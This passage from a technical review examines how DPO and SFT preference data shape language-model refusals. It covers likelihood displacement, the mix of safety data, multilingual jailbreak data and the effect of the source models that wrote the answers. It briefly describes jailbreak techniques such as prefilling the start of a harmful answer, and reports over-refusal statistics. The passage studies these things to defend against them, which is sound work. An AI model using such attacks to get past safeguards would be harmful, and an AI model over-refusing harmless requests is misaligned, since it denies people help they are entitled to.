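Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, trace two weaknesses of DPO in safety training to its gradient. One is that a preference pair gets less weight as the model learns to favor the safe response. Once the log-probability of the safe response has gained $C$ more than that of the harmful one, the weight falls to roughly $e^{-\beta C}$ or less. With β at 0.5, the value in their experiments, a $C$ of 10 cuts the weight to less than 1% of its maximum. The safe response may then stop gaining probability before the model refuses reliably.

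The other weakness is that DPO doesn't directly push down responses outside the training pairs. If their gradients line up with those of the training pairs, these responses can gain probability at the expense of the refusal. An attacker can exploit this, for example by writing the first few words of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. The gradient analysis shows that such responses can gain probability, but not how often they do.

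Their proposed loss keeps the push towards the safe response constant but lets the push against the harmful response fade as that response becomes less likely. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the pair weight ruined a model, but that test also removed the limit on the push against rejected responses, so the finding does not necessarily conflict with the newer loss.

A large margin on the training pairs can even coincide with worse safety. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 20,000 pairs from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, half with safe prompts and half with unsafe ones. They estimated how much knowing the prompt reduced the model's uncertainty about each response. They then split the pairs in half according to how much this estimate differed between the two responses, and trained models on each half.

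Training on the half with larger differences produced larger margins but less safe models. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on the other half scored 1.28% higher on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, and 4% higher on the unsafe part of XSTest. Both gaps are small, and the second amounts to about eight answers out of 200. Still, a developer who looked only at the training margins would have picked the less safe model.

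#### Brand choices that the data hardly mentions

Preference training can also change behaviour on subjects the pairs barely cover. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, and separately to recommend some brands and then pick one. In 26 categories, the most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand. For running shoes, the models most often named Nike but most often picked Brooks.

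To find out when this preference forms, Parikh tested checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and Olmo 3.1 32B. Parikh gave each checkpoint a short list of brands and measured how likely it was to continue "I'd pick" with each one. During DPO, the probability of the commonly picked brand relative to the commonly named one rose by 24 points in Olmo 3 7B, 11 in Tülu 3 8B and 16 in Olmo 3.1 32B.

Parikh then searched about 260,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs for requests for advice in the 26 categories. The chosen response named the commonly picked brand three times, and the rejected response named it once. Choices other than brands also changed. When asked to choose a sauce, Olmo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO.

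Parikh suspects that the models pick up the preferences of whichever models judge or write the answers used in training. DPO moved Tülu 3's picks 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends (90% interval 2 to 14), but the test used a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that labelled the data. A similar test on the two Olmo models, with Qwen 3 32B as the possible source, found changes of −4 and +3 points, and both intervals included zero.

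The result for Olmo 3 7B also depends on the measure. When Parikh let that model write its picks freely, they hardly changed during DPO and changed only in the reinforcement learning stage. All three models come from Ai2 and share much of their recipe, and the search could have missed indirect associations in the data. Even so, a dataset with very few harmful prompts could change how a model handles them through pairs about other subjects, and counting harmful prompts alone would not reveal this effect.

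### How two refusals can produce compliance

The worked example assumed that one response in each pair refused and the other complied. When both refuse, training can still do more than make the model prefer better refusals, because the DPO loss can fall while both responses lose probability, and the lost probability has to go to other responses.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of chosen responses. They call it catastrophic if the probability shifts to responses with the opposite meaning. It is harmless if the responses that become more likely are about as good, such as the same refusal in different words.

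A small invented example shows how this can happen. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers and scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of this list with the word's own list. Suppose each list has only two numbers, and training raises the score of "No" relative to "Never". If the words' own lists stay fixed, a training step moves the text's list in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which here is (1, −1).

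| Word | Its list | Change in score per unit step |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | (2, 0) | +2 |
| No | (−2, 0) | −2 |
| Never | (−3, 1) | −4 |

"No" gains on "Never", in line with the label, but "Yes" gains even more. The two negative words have much in common, so subtracting one from the other removes most of their shared meaning, and the remainder happens to point towards "Yes".

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained each model on one-word responses to a single prompt, which asked whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No", averaged over ten prompts, fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01. "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. The failure can therefore occur without a large dataset or conflicting labels.

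They then tested refusals with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two models that already refused most harmful requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a compliant answer. If a pair had one of each, they marked the refusal as preferred. If both responses were of the same type, a reward model chose the preferred one. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals.

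| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and refusals on unseen prompts fell by similar amounts. The data contained no pairs in which a compliant response was preferred to a refusal. Training only on pairs of refusals also lowered the refusal rates, as did training only on pairs of compliant responses.

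To find the pairs responsible, the team derived a similarity score from the model's internal representations:

$$\text{CHES}=H_c\cdot H_r-\lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

$H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of the model's hidden-state vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. On UltraFeedback, training on sets of pairs with higher scores caused larger drops in the probability of chosen responses. The edit distance between the two responses didn't predict these drops. Scores also tended to be high when the rejected response was longer than the chosen one, so the team adjusted the score for length before using it to filter safety data.

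Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards the chosen response, to the loss also prevented the fall but raised refusals less than filtering did.

These models had at most 8 billion parameters and trained only on unsafe prompts, so the size of the effect in a full mixture is uncertain. Razin and colleagues note that displacement may often be harmless when the goal is general instruction following. Still, to judge a safety dataset, a developer needs to know how many of the rejected responses are refusals, as well as how many of the chosen ones are.

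### How much the chosen response matters

Pan and colleagues reach a conclusion that seems to conflict with this one. In their experiments, the quality of the chosen response largely determined how well DPO worked, and the rejected response mattered much less. They started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and gave each prompt five responses of different quality, as scored by a reward model. They then changed one side of the pair at a time. These are the results for 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs:

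| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 12.7 | 46.8 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 58.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 61.3 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 58.6 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 59.4 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 58.7 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best quality raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response moved it by at most 2.9 points. The rejected response still affected the TruthfulQA score, which varied by 3.6 points with the same chosen responses.

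A further experiment separated the quality of the chosen response from the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap similar added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, but widening the gap with the same chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4. In another test, the model generated new rejected responses as it trained, and DPO scored 37.6, close to the 35.8 from continuing SFT on the chosen responses.

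None of the five benchmarks in the study tests refusals, and a reward model's idea of quality may not match what developers want for harmful requests. A more general result from the same study helps to reconcile it with likelihood displacement. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently, from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

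$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Training favours a response when it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. For a recipe or a proof, a good chosen response can differ from many kinds of bad response, so swapping one bad answer for another may change little. For a harmful request, it matters much more whether the rejected response refuses or complies. If the chosen responses refuse and the rejected ones comply, training favours refusal. If both refuse, training can favour one wording over another, but the data contain no evidence against compliance. Improving the chosen refusals would not add that evidence, so the dataset also needs compliant answers among the rejected responses.

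## How many safety prompts, and of what kinds

A developer who adds safety prompts to a training mixture has to decide how many to add and how to vary them. Harmful requests differ in topic, phrasing and language, and the mixture can also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Adding more safety prompts often makes the model comply with fewer harmful requests, but sometimes only because it refuses more requests of every kind.

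### Removing the safety data from Tülu 3

In 2024, Lambert and colleagues retrained the 8B SFT model of Tülu 3 without its safety datasets, and its average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7. None of the other 11 scores moved by more than two points, and both maths scores rose slightly. The team concluded that safety data is largely independent of other skills, so adding it does little harm to them.

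This experiment removed all the safety prompts at once, both harmful and harmless, so it can't show how many the model needed or which kinds mattered. General prompts also affected safety. The safety average rose to 95.2 when the team left out WildChat and kept the safety data.

### Number of pairs, topics and attack styles

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) varied the safety data for DPO in more detail. They gathered 2,949 harmful requests from nine public datasets, sorted them by hand into 27 topics, and applied 20 styles of jailbreak attack. The resulting dataset, Egida, has 61,830 prompts, including versions without a jailbreak.

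The team merged the 27 topics into nine groups, six for training and three for testing. The test prompts also used different attack styles from the training prompts, so the scores measure how well training carried over to unfamiliar requests.

The experiments started from four finished chat models, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. Each model answered the training prompts, and the team kept only the prompts that drew an unsafe answer. The unsafe answer became the rejected response, and a safe answer from one of two other models became the chosen one. This produced between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs per model. Every pair therefore contrasted a safe answer with an unsafe one, whereas most pairs in the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues contained two refusals.

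Training on the full set lowered the attack success rate by 10 to 30 points. Three of the models achieved most of this reduction with the first 2,000 pairs, while the smaller Qwen model improved steadily with more pairs. The team also trained models on one, two, four or six topic groups, and on between one and 12 attack styles. More variety lowered attack success in some cases, but not significantly, and the number of pairs had a stronger effect.

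Variety may still matter in general. All four models had already learned to refuse many harmful requests, so a narrow set of examples may have been enough to strengthen that behaviour. A model that hasn't learned to refuse could need a wider range. Attack success also varied much more between attack styles than between topics, and the most effective style differed from model to model.

Model family mattered more than model size. With 1,000 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model became safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. A dataset large enough for one family may therefore be too small for another.

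#### Over-refusal after Egida training

The team measured over-refusal on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look toxic. Refusal rates stayed fairly stable in three of the models after training on up to about 6,500 pairs. The larger Llama model, which was also the safest, refused more than 20% of the prompts after training on nearly 4,000 pairs.

The team then added prompts from other sources to build training sets of 10,000 to 100,000 examples. After training on 50,000 examples, the smaller Llama model refused up to 35% of the main OR-Bench set and 70% of its hardest prompts. The larger Qwen model's refusal rate stayed stable even with 100,000. These rates come from a keyword search, which can count a helpful answer as a refusal if it opens with "I'm sorry".

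Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also mixed general preference pairs with the harmful prompts in different proportions. Every mixture led to higher attack success than training on harmful prompts alone, so they advise against mixing. However, they compared the mixtures only on attack success, which doesn't show whether the general pairs would have prevented over-refusal.

#### Prompts that match a model's weaknesses

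A smaller dataset can also work better if its prompts target what the model gets wrong. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) removed the safety training from four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Then, over 15 rounds, they generated new attacks based on those that had worked against the current model and built preference pairs from the model's own answers. Each training stage used about 1,000 pairs.

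Models trained on the targeted prompts had 17.1% better safety on a group of attack datasets than the same models trained on a fixed, human-labelled dataset of about 70,000 pairs. The targeted training used as little as one eleventh of the data. The two datasets also differed in who wrote the responses and how they were labelled, so the choice of prompts may explain only part of the gain.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

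The clearest evidence for including harmless lookalikes comes from SFT. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) tested WildJailbreak, one of the safety collections in Tülu 3. WildJailbreak contains four kinds of prompts (plain and adversarial, harmful and harmless). The adversarial harmless prompts look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing dangerous. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 50,000 prompts of each kind and 300,000 general instructions, from which they had removed refusals, then repeated the training with some kinds left out.

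| Safety data added | HarmBench: attack success | WildJailbreak: attack success | XSTest: safe prompts refused | WildJailbreak: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| Plain only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 2.8% |

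Training on harmful prompts alone gave the lowest attack success rate on WildJailbreak, but the model also refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. XSTest detected little of this over-refusal because its safe prompts use alarming words but don't look like jailbreaks.

The form of the harmful prompts mattered too. Training on plain prompts made the model refuse plain requests but gave little protection against adversarial ones. On Do-Anything-Now, attacks succeeded 43.7% of the time after training on plain prompts and 16.0% after training on adversarial ones. The difference was similar on WildJailbreak's own test prompts, but these resemble its training data, which favours the models trained on adversarial prompts. Variety had a smaller effect in Egida, possibly because its models had already had safety training and all its mixtures contained harmful prompts.

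The researchers also varied the amount of safety data alongside 150,000 general examples. Adding only 2,000 safety examples clearly improved results. The model needed up to 60,000 to score above 95% on a measure that averages safe handling of harmful prompts with willingness to answer harmless ones.

### The share of safety data

The share of safety examples in the training mixture can matter even when their number stays the same. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) describes SFT runs that combined a fixed set of 4,000 safety examples with between 4,000 and 20,000 general ones. As the general data grew, the safety share fell from a half to a sixth, and the models kept more of their general abilities but gained less safety.

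Too large a share of safety data can cause over-refusal. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) cites earlier work in which adding up to 5% safety data was enough to keep a model safe during fine-tuning on another task, while larger shares could lead to exaggerated refusals. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports this problem during SFT of a small Brazilian-Portuguese model. Its developers increased the harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465 but left the amount of general data unchanged, so the general share fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled.

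Restoring the general share fixed most of the problem, but the model still refused some questions about helping a friend in crisis. The developers solved this by adding more examples of helpful answers about crises. They tracked these changes on only 34 harmless prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain.

More safety data can raise harmful compliance. *DataRx* (2026) describes models trained on maths problems and safety examples together. The models became less safe as the share of safety data from the BeaverTails collection rose. A small amount of data from another collection, Aegis, cut attack success sharply, but adding more sometimes raised it again. The researchers suspect the causes were poor-quality answers in BeaverTails and too narrow a range of risks in the Aegis sample. Across the study, safer models generally refused more harmless prompts.

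Some developers test different mixes to find a balance. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) reports fine-tuning runs with 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples and 600 to 1,400 examples meant to prevent over-refusal. Using 1,200 of each gave the best balance. The paper tested this with one selection method and over a narrow range, so it doesn't show that equal numbers work best in general.

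### Languages and local content

A model can appear safe in English but still comply with harmful requests in other languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) found that Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct gave no harmful answers to 200 HarmBench requests in English, but the attack success rate was 13.7% on translated versions.

The team expanded 2,000 harmful prompts into training data for 44 languages. They replaced the harmful words in each prompt with labelled slots, translated the rest, and filled the slots again. In an invented example, "How do I sneak [item] into [place]?" becomes harmless if the item is a birthday cake and the place is an office. Other versions use names of local groups, events or institutions.

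The table's third column gives each kind's weight in SFT for the Apertus models, and the last gives the preference pairs for Apertus 8B. The team fine-tuned the Llama and Olmo models on a sample of 400,000 SFT examples in the same proportions.

| Kind of prompt | SFT examples | Weight in SFT | DPO pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 91,642 | 4.2% | 1,758 |
| Harmful, with local content | 39,168 | 1.8% | 354 |
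| Harmful, unwrapped | 20,724 | 2.5% | 1,278 |
| Harmful, in a jailbreak | 56,258 | 2.0% | 1,698 |
| Harmless, safe to answer fully | 120,349 | 5.5% | 8,462 |
| Harmless, with some details withheld | 10,713 | 0.5% | 830 |
| Harmless, unwrapped | 22,413 | 4.5% | 21,166 |
| Harmless, in a jailbreak | 22,446 | 2.5% | 7,817 |
| Short harmless requests | 25,103 | 3.0% | 14,909 |
| General instructions | 1,851,189 | 73.5% | None |
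| Total | 2,260,005 | 100% | 58,272 |

The SFT data contains 207,792 harmful prompts and 201,024 harmless ones from the safety set. It includes short harmless requests because nearly all the other short requests in the safety data led to refusals, and a model could have learned to refuse short requests in general.

Only 9% of the pairs in the preference data have harmful prompts. The team built these pairs from the model's own answers, and a harmful prompt produced a pair only if the model sometimes refused it and sometimes complied. After SFT, the model never complied with most harmful prompts, so most of these prompts produced no pair.

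The next table shows average results on HarmBench in 60 languages. "Before" means the chat model as its developers released it. The over-refusal rates come from a matching set of harmless prompts.

| Model | Attack success: before | After SFT | After DPO | Over-refusal: before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 23.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
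| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |

Attack success and over-refusal both fell for the two Apertus models, so they became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The Llama model's attack success fell sharply with almost no rise in over-refusal. Olmo's attack success fell by 18.6 points, but its over-refusal rose by 17.1 points, so much of its improvement may reflect a greater tendency to refuse anything that resembles a harmful request. An English-only evaluation would have missed this change, because in English Olmo's attack success fell from 1.3% to 0.3% and its over-refusal stayed at about 10%.

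Over-refusal also depended on the test. On OR-Bench, Olmo's refusal rate fell slightly over the whole of training, from 52.5% to 49.8%, while Llama's rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. Neither test contains only clearly harmless prompts. Human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels they checked in the new dataset, and the team's judge model classified about 20% of the OR-Bench prompts as harmful. Most of the extra refusals after SFT were partial or hedged answers.

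Unlike the training in the Tülu 3 experiment, this training reduced other abilities. Llama's score on GSM8K, a maths test, dropped from 84.0 to 68.5. The team suggests that the quality of the general instructions may be part of the reason.

#### Share, balance and unfamiliar languages

The team also trained the base version of Apertus 8B on the safety data without the general instructions, which helps to separate the effect of the overall share of safety data from the effect of the balance within it. Safety data went from about a quarter of the training weight to all of it, but neither error rate changed much. After SFT, attack success was 3.0%, compared with 3.3% for the full mixture, and over-refusal was 12.5%, compared with 13.5%. Instruction following got much worse, with the IFEval score falling from 67.8 to 46.8.

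Over-refusal may therefore depend more on the balance between harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes than on the total share of safety data. In the Manacá experiment, the developers added many refusals but no general examples, so the balance between refusing and helping also changed.

Training also reduced attack success in the 16 test languages that the models had not trained on, to nearly the same level as in the other 44. Requests with local terms and otherwise identical requests with generic terms produced harmful answers about equally often, but the sets of requests that succeeded overlapped by less than half. Adding local prompts can therefore expose different failures even if the average attack success rate stays the same.

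### What DPO added to SFT in Hausa

A small study of Hausa, a West African language, also found fewer false refusals after DPO, but the result is harder to interpret. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) machine-translated 10,000 preference examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, and people corrected 3,000 of them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on either the corrected examples or the full set, first with SFT and then with DPO. They tested on 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts.

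| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Language quality on harmful prompts (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 0.021 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 40.5% | 0.238 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 0.350 |
| SFT and DPO, 3,000 examples | 11.0% | 0.023 |
| SFT and DPO, 10,000 examples | 11.0% | 0.036 |

All five versions scored 100% for refusing harmful prompts, but the judge model also counted incoherent answers as safe. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, the untrained model described the shop, and the DPO versions gave similar, rambling answers. DPO may have lowered false refusals mainly by undoing SFT, without making the model better at recognising harmful requests.

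The extra machine-translated safety examples reduced false refusals after SFT from 40.5% to 24.5% and improved the language, but they made no difference to false refusals after DPO. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute this to pairs in which both responses were safe, which taught the model little about when to refuse.

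## Answers from several source models and their effect on safety

Two datasets with identical prompts can affect safety differently if different models wrote the answers. Most open preference datasets contain answers from several models, which write them far more cheaply than people do. UltraFeedback used 17 models to get varied answers. Mixing models can also remove the need for a judge, as in the Delta Learning method, where the label depends only on which model wrote each answer.

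But answers from different models differ in more than quality. Each model has its own style, such as opening with a summary or refusing in a set phrase. If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, these differences in style match the labels perfectly. Suppose GPT-4o writes the chosen responses to 1,000 harmful requests, and the model in training writes the rejected ones. If both models refuse 800 of the requests and only GPT-4o refuses the other 200, the responses differ in style in all 1,000 pairs but in safety in only 200. Training can then lower the DPO loss on every pair just by making the model sound more like GPT-4o.

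### DPO on other models' answers

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found a related problem in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, which compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning method in the older procedure. Under PPO, the model writes new answers throughout training and a reward model scores them. DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, which may look nothing like the model's own answers.

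They showed the danger with a prompt that has only three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 50% each and never gives the third. The dataset has one pair, which prefers the first answer to the second. If the trained model gives these two answers probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This is zero whenever $b$ is zero. A model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore has a perfect loss, although nobody judged the third answer. PPO rules this out because it penalises the model for writing answers that the reference model would not.

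To test the effect on safety, the team trained Llama 2 7B first on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and then on SafeRLHF, a dataset of preference pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Another model rated the results.

| Training | Answers rated safe |
|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca only | 41.6% |
| DPO on SafeRLHF pairs | 55.4% |
| The same, with SFT on SafeRLHF's safe answers first | 71.8% |
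| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% |
| DPO on the model's own answers, first round | 86.7% |
| DPO on the model's own answers, second round | 99.7% |
| PPO | 99.5% |

Extra SFT brought the model closer to the answers in the dataset and added 16.4 points. Removing pairs whose answers had the same safety label added another 24 points, although the answers still came from the same sources. A mismatch between the model and the data therefore explains only part of the poor first result. The model trained on its own answers was much less helpful than the PPO model, so it may have become safe partly by giving less useful answers.

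### Seven ways to build a pair

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested the choice of source models directly. They started with six pretrained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They trained each with SFT on 50,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 from SafeRLHF, then with DPO on 10,000 pairs. Each comparison used the same prompts and varied only how the pairs were built.

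Three of the methods labeled answers by their source. The model's own answer was always rejected, and the chosen answer came from GPT-4o, a larger open model or the original dataset, where people had preferred it. In three others, a reward model picked the best and worst answers from a pool. Depending on the method, the pool contained several answers from the model itself, one from each of the six models, or answers from those six plus GPT-4o and four larger models. The seventh method used the dataset's original pairs.

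With prompts from UltraFeedback, the methods performed about equally well on general tasks. For each model, the average across five tests of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness varied by no more than two points between methods. Some scores on individual tests varied more. One Mistral model trained with GPT-4o's answers as the chosen responses scored 37% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 47% after training on the original pairs, but gained 11 points on TruthfulQA. None of the five tests involves writing code or a long answer, so the methods could still differ on such tasks.

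With prompts from SafeRLHF, the results diverged sharply. The team gave each trained model 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. These are the attack success rates from the paper's appendix, with averages added:

| Chosen over rejected response | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.1 | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
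|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred over own | 51% | 64% | 31% | 56% | 69% | 68% | 57% |
| GPT-4o over own | 53% | 56% | 30% | 52% | 66% | 66% | 54% |
| Larger model over own | 47% | 50% | 33% | 62% | 69% | 68% | 55% |
| Best over worst, six models | 39% | 26% | 3% | 17% | 45% | 40% | 28% |
| Best over worst, 11 models | 25% | 30% | 4% | 5% | 30% | 39% | 22% |
| Original pairs | 22% | 27% | 4% | 25% | 35% | 41% | 26% |
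| Best over worst, own answers | 10% | 16% | 1% | 3% | 27% | 29% | 14% |

Training on a model's own answers gave the lowest rate for all six models. A repeat with 10,000 prompts from another safety dataset, HH-RLHF, led to the same conclusion.

Average attack success was lower with 11 source models than with six, so the table doesn't quite support the suggestion in the paper's title that adding source models makes safety worse. For three of the six models, attack success with the 11-model pool was within three points of the result with the model's own answers, a difference too small to mean much with 100 test prompts. The main difference was between methods that set the label according to the answer's author and those that didn't.

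The first method uses the same chosen responses as the original pairs and differs only in the rejected ones. Using the model's own answers as the rejected responses more than doubled average attack success, from 26% to 57%. The original pairs also came from several models, according to Wang and colleagues, so mixing source models can't be enough to cause the failure.

#### Author or label?

The model may have learned to recognise which model wrote each answer, but poor labels could also explain the result. All six models had already trained on safety data, so their own answers probably included many refusals. The first three methods marked those refusals as rejected without checking them, whereas a reward model could mark a refusal as chosen regardless of which model wrote it.

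Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' Egida experiments support this second explanation. Their pairs also set another model's answer against the trained model's own, but the first was always safe and the second unsafe, and attacks succeeded less often after training. A model can therefore still learn to refuse when the preferred answers always come from another model and the rejected ones from itself. However, the Egida models had much more safety training beforehand, so the two experiments aren't a clean comparison.

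Wang and colleagues favour the first explanation and offer two kinds of evidence, the first of which is the training loss. The loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o's answers were the chosen responses, but it fell slowly and stayed fairly high when the pairs contained only the model's own answers. A pair with a loss of 0.01 has a weight of only about 0.01 in the gradient, so once the model can tell chosen from rejected responses by style, it gets almost no training signal about safety.

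The other evidence comes from a linear classifier, a very simple program for telling chosen responses from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, but its scores for the two responses overlapped much more when the same model had written both. Across the models and datasets, attacks succeeded least often when the pairs were moderately hard for the classifier to separate. Very easy pairs may teach only style, while very hard ones may differ too little in safety or have inconsistent labels.

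However, the classifier's results don't establish whether it is detecting the source model or a difference in safety, because a perfect set of refusals paired with harmful answers would also be easy to separate. To distinguish the two, researchers could keep the source models fixed and compare pairs with and without a real difference in safety.

The team also tried to find the feature that revealed which model had written a response. Attack success was 51% with the original data, 49% after they matched the average lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, 60% after they stripped out formatting marks, and 53% after they kept only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt. If the trained models did learn to recognise which model had written a response, they used a subtler feature or a combination of these.

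#### What the attack success rates miss

The result also depends on how one counts refusals. A second score in the appendix counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. By that measure, the 11-model pool did best, with an average attack success rate of 36%, compared with 54% for the model's own answers. The GPT-4o judge is probably more reliable here, because an answer can be harmless without containing a stock phrase. In one extreme case, a Mistral model had an attack success rate of 89% by keywords and 3% according to GPT-4o.

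The safety tests contained only harmful requests, so some of the safest models may simply refuse too many requests. The appendix gives no rates for the models before DPO, so it is unclear whether the worst datasets made the models less safe or just failed to improve them. No trained model had more than 8 billion parameters, and larger models might react differently.

### Refusals in the model's own words

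Developers at the video platform Bilibili faced a similar choice when they built a small Chinese and English chat model with 1.9 billion parameters. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe two ways of making safety pairs. In the first, a person wrote the chosen response, a refusal, and the rejected response was the SFT model's normal answer. In the second, the team instructed the SFT model to refuse and used its own refusal as the chosen response.

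The human refusals made the model refuse too often and lose some of its earlier abilities. The team used the model's own refusals instead, because these taught it to turn down unsafe requests without the side effects. The team attributes the side effects to the human refusals' high perplexity, which means the model assigned them a low probability. Training had to change the model a lot to make them likely.

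The report's example suggests another possible cause. The human-written refusal to explain how to create a computer virus contains only an apology and an invitation to ask something else, so it would fit almost any prompt. The model's own refusal mentions computer viruses. Training on the generic refusal could teach a model to refuse in general, even if that refusal had been written by a model. Li and colleagues give no refusal rates for either method, so their finding is useful as a report from practice but is weak evidence about the cause.

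### Learning from the gap between two weak models

Other experiments showed clear gains from training on pairs labeled according to which model wrote each answer. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the source of the method used for Olmo 3's preference data, proposes that a model can improve by learning from the difference between two answers, even if neither is better than what it can already write. In that case, SFT on the better answer would have no effect or make the model worse, because the model would also copy the answer's weaknesses.

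A small experiment shows how strong this effect can be. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote about six bold section headings per answer. The researchers trained it on answers with two or three headings:

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with three | 4.4 |
| DPO, three preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three preferred to three | 6.1 |

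SFT moved the model towards using three headings. DPO pushed it in the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, far beyond anything in the data, until it turned nearly every word into a heading. This helps to explain why a weak answer can improve a stronger model. It also shows why a difference in habits between two source models could be dangerous, since DPO amplifies any consistent difference, even one unrelated to quality.

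The researchers also proved a version of the hypothesis for a much simpler kind of model, which sorts points into two classes. A student learns to prefer the answers of one teacher, $\theta_c$, to those of a weaker teacher, $\theta_r$. On average, each training step moves the student in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

Each $\theta$ is a list of numbers that defines a model, and dividing it by its length leaves only its direction. The better teacher points closer to the correct answer, so the difference between the two teachers also points partly towards it. The teachers' errors add noise, but with many dimensions this noise rarely reinforces the student's errors. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of such teacher pairs will improve the student once there are more than 2,000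 dimensions.

#### Gains for an 8B model

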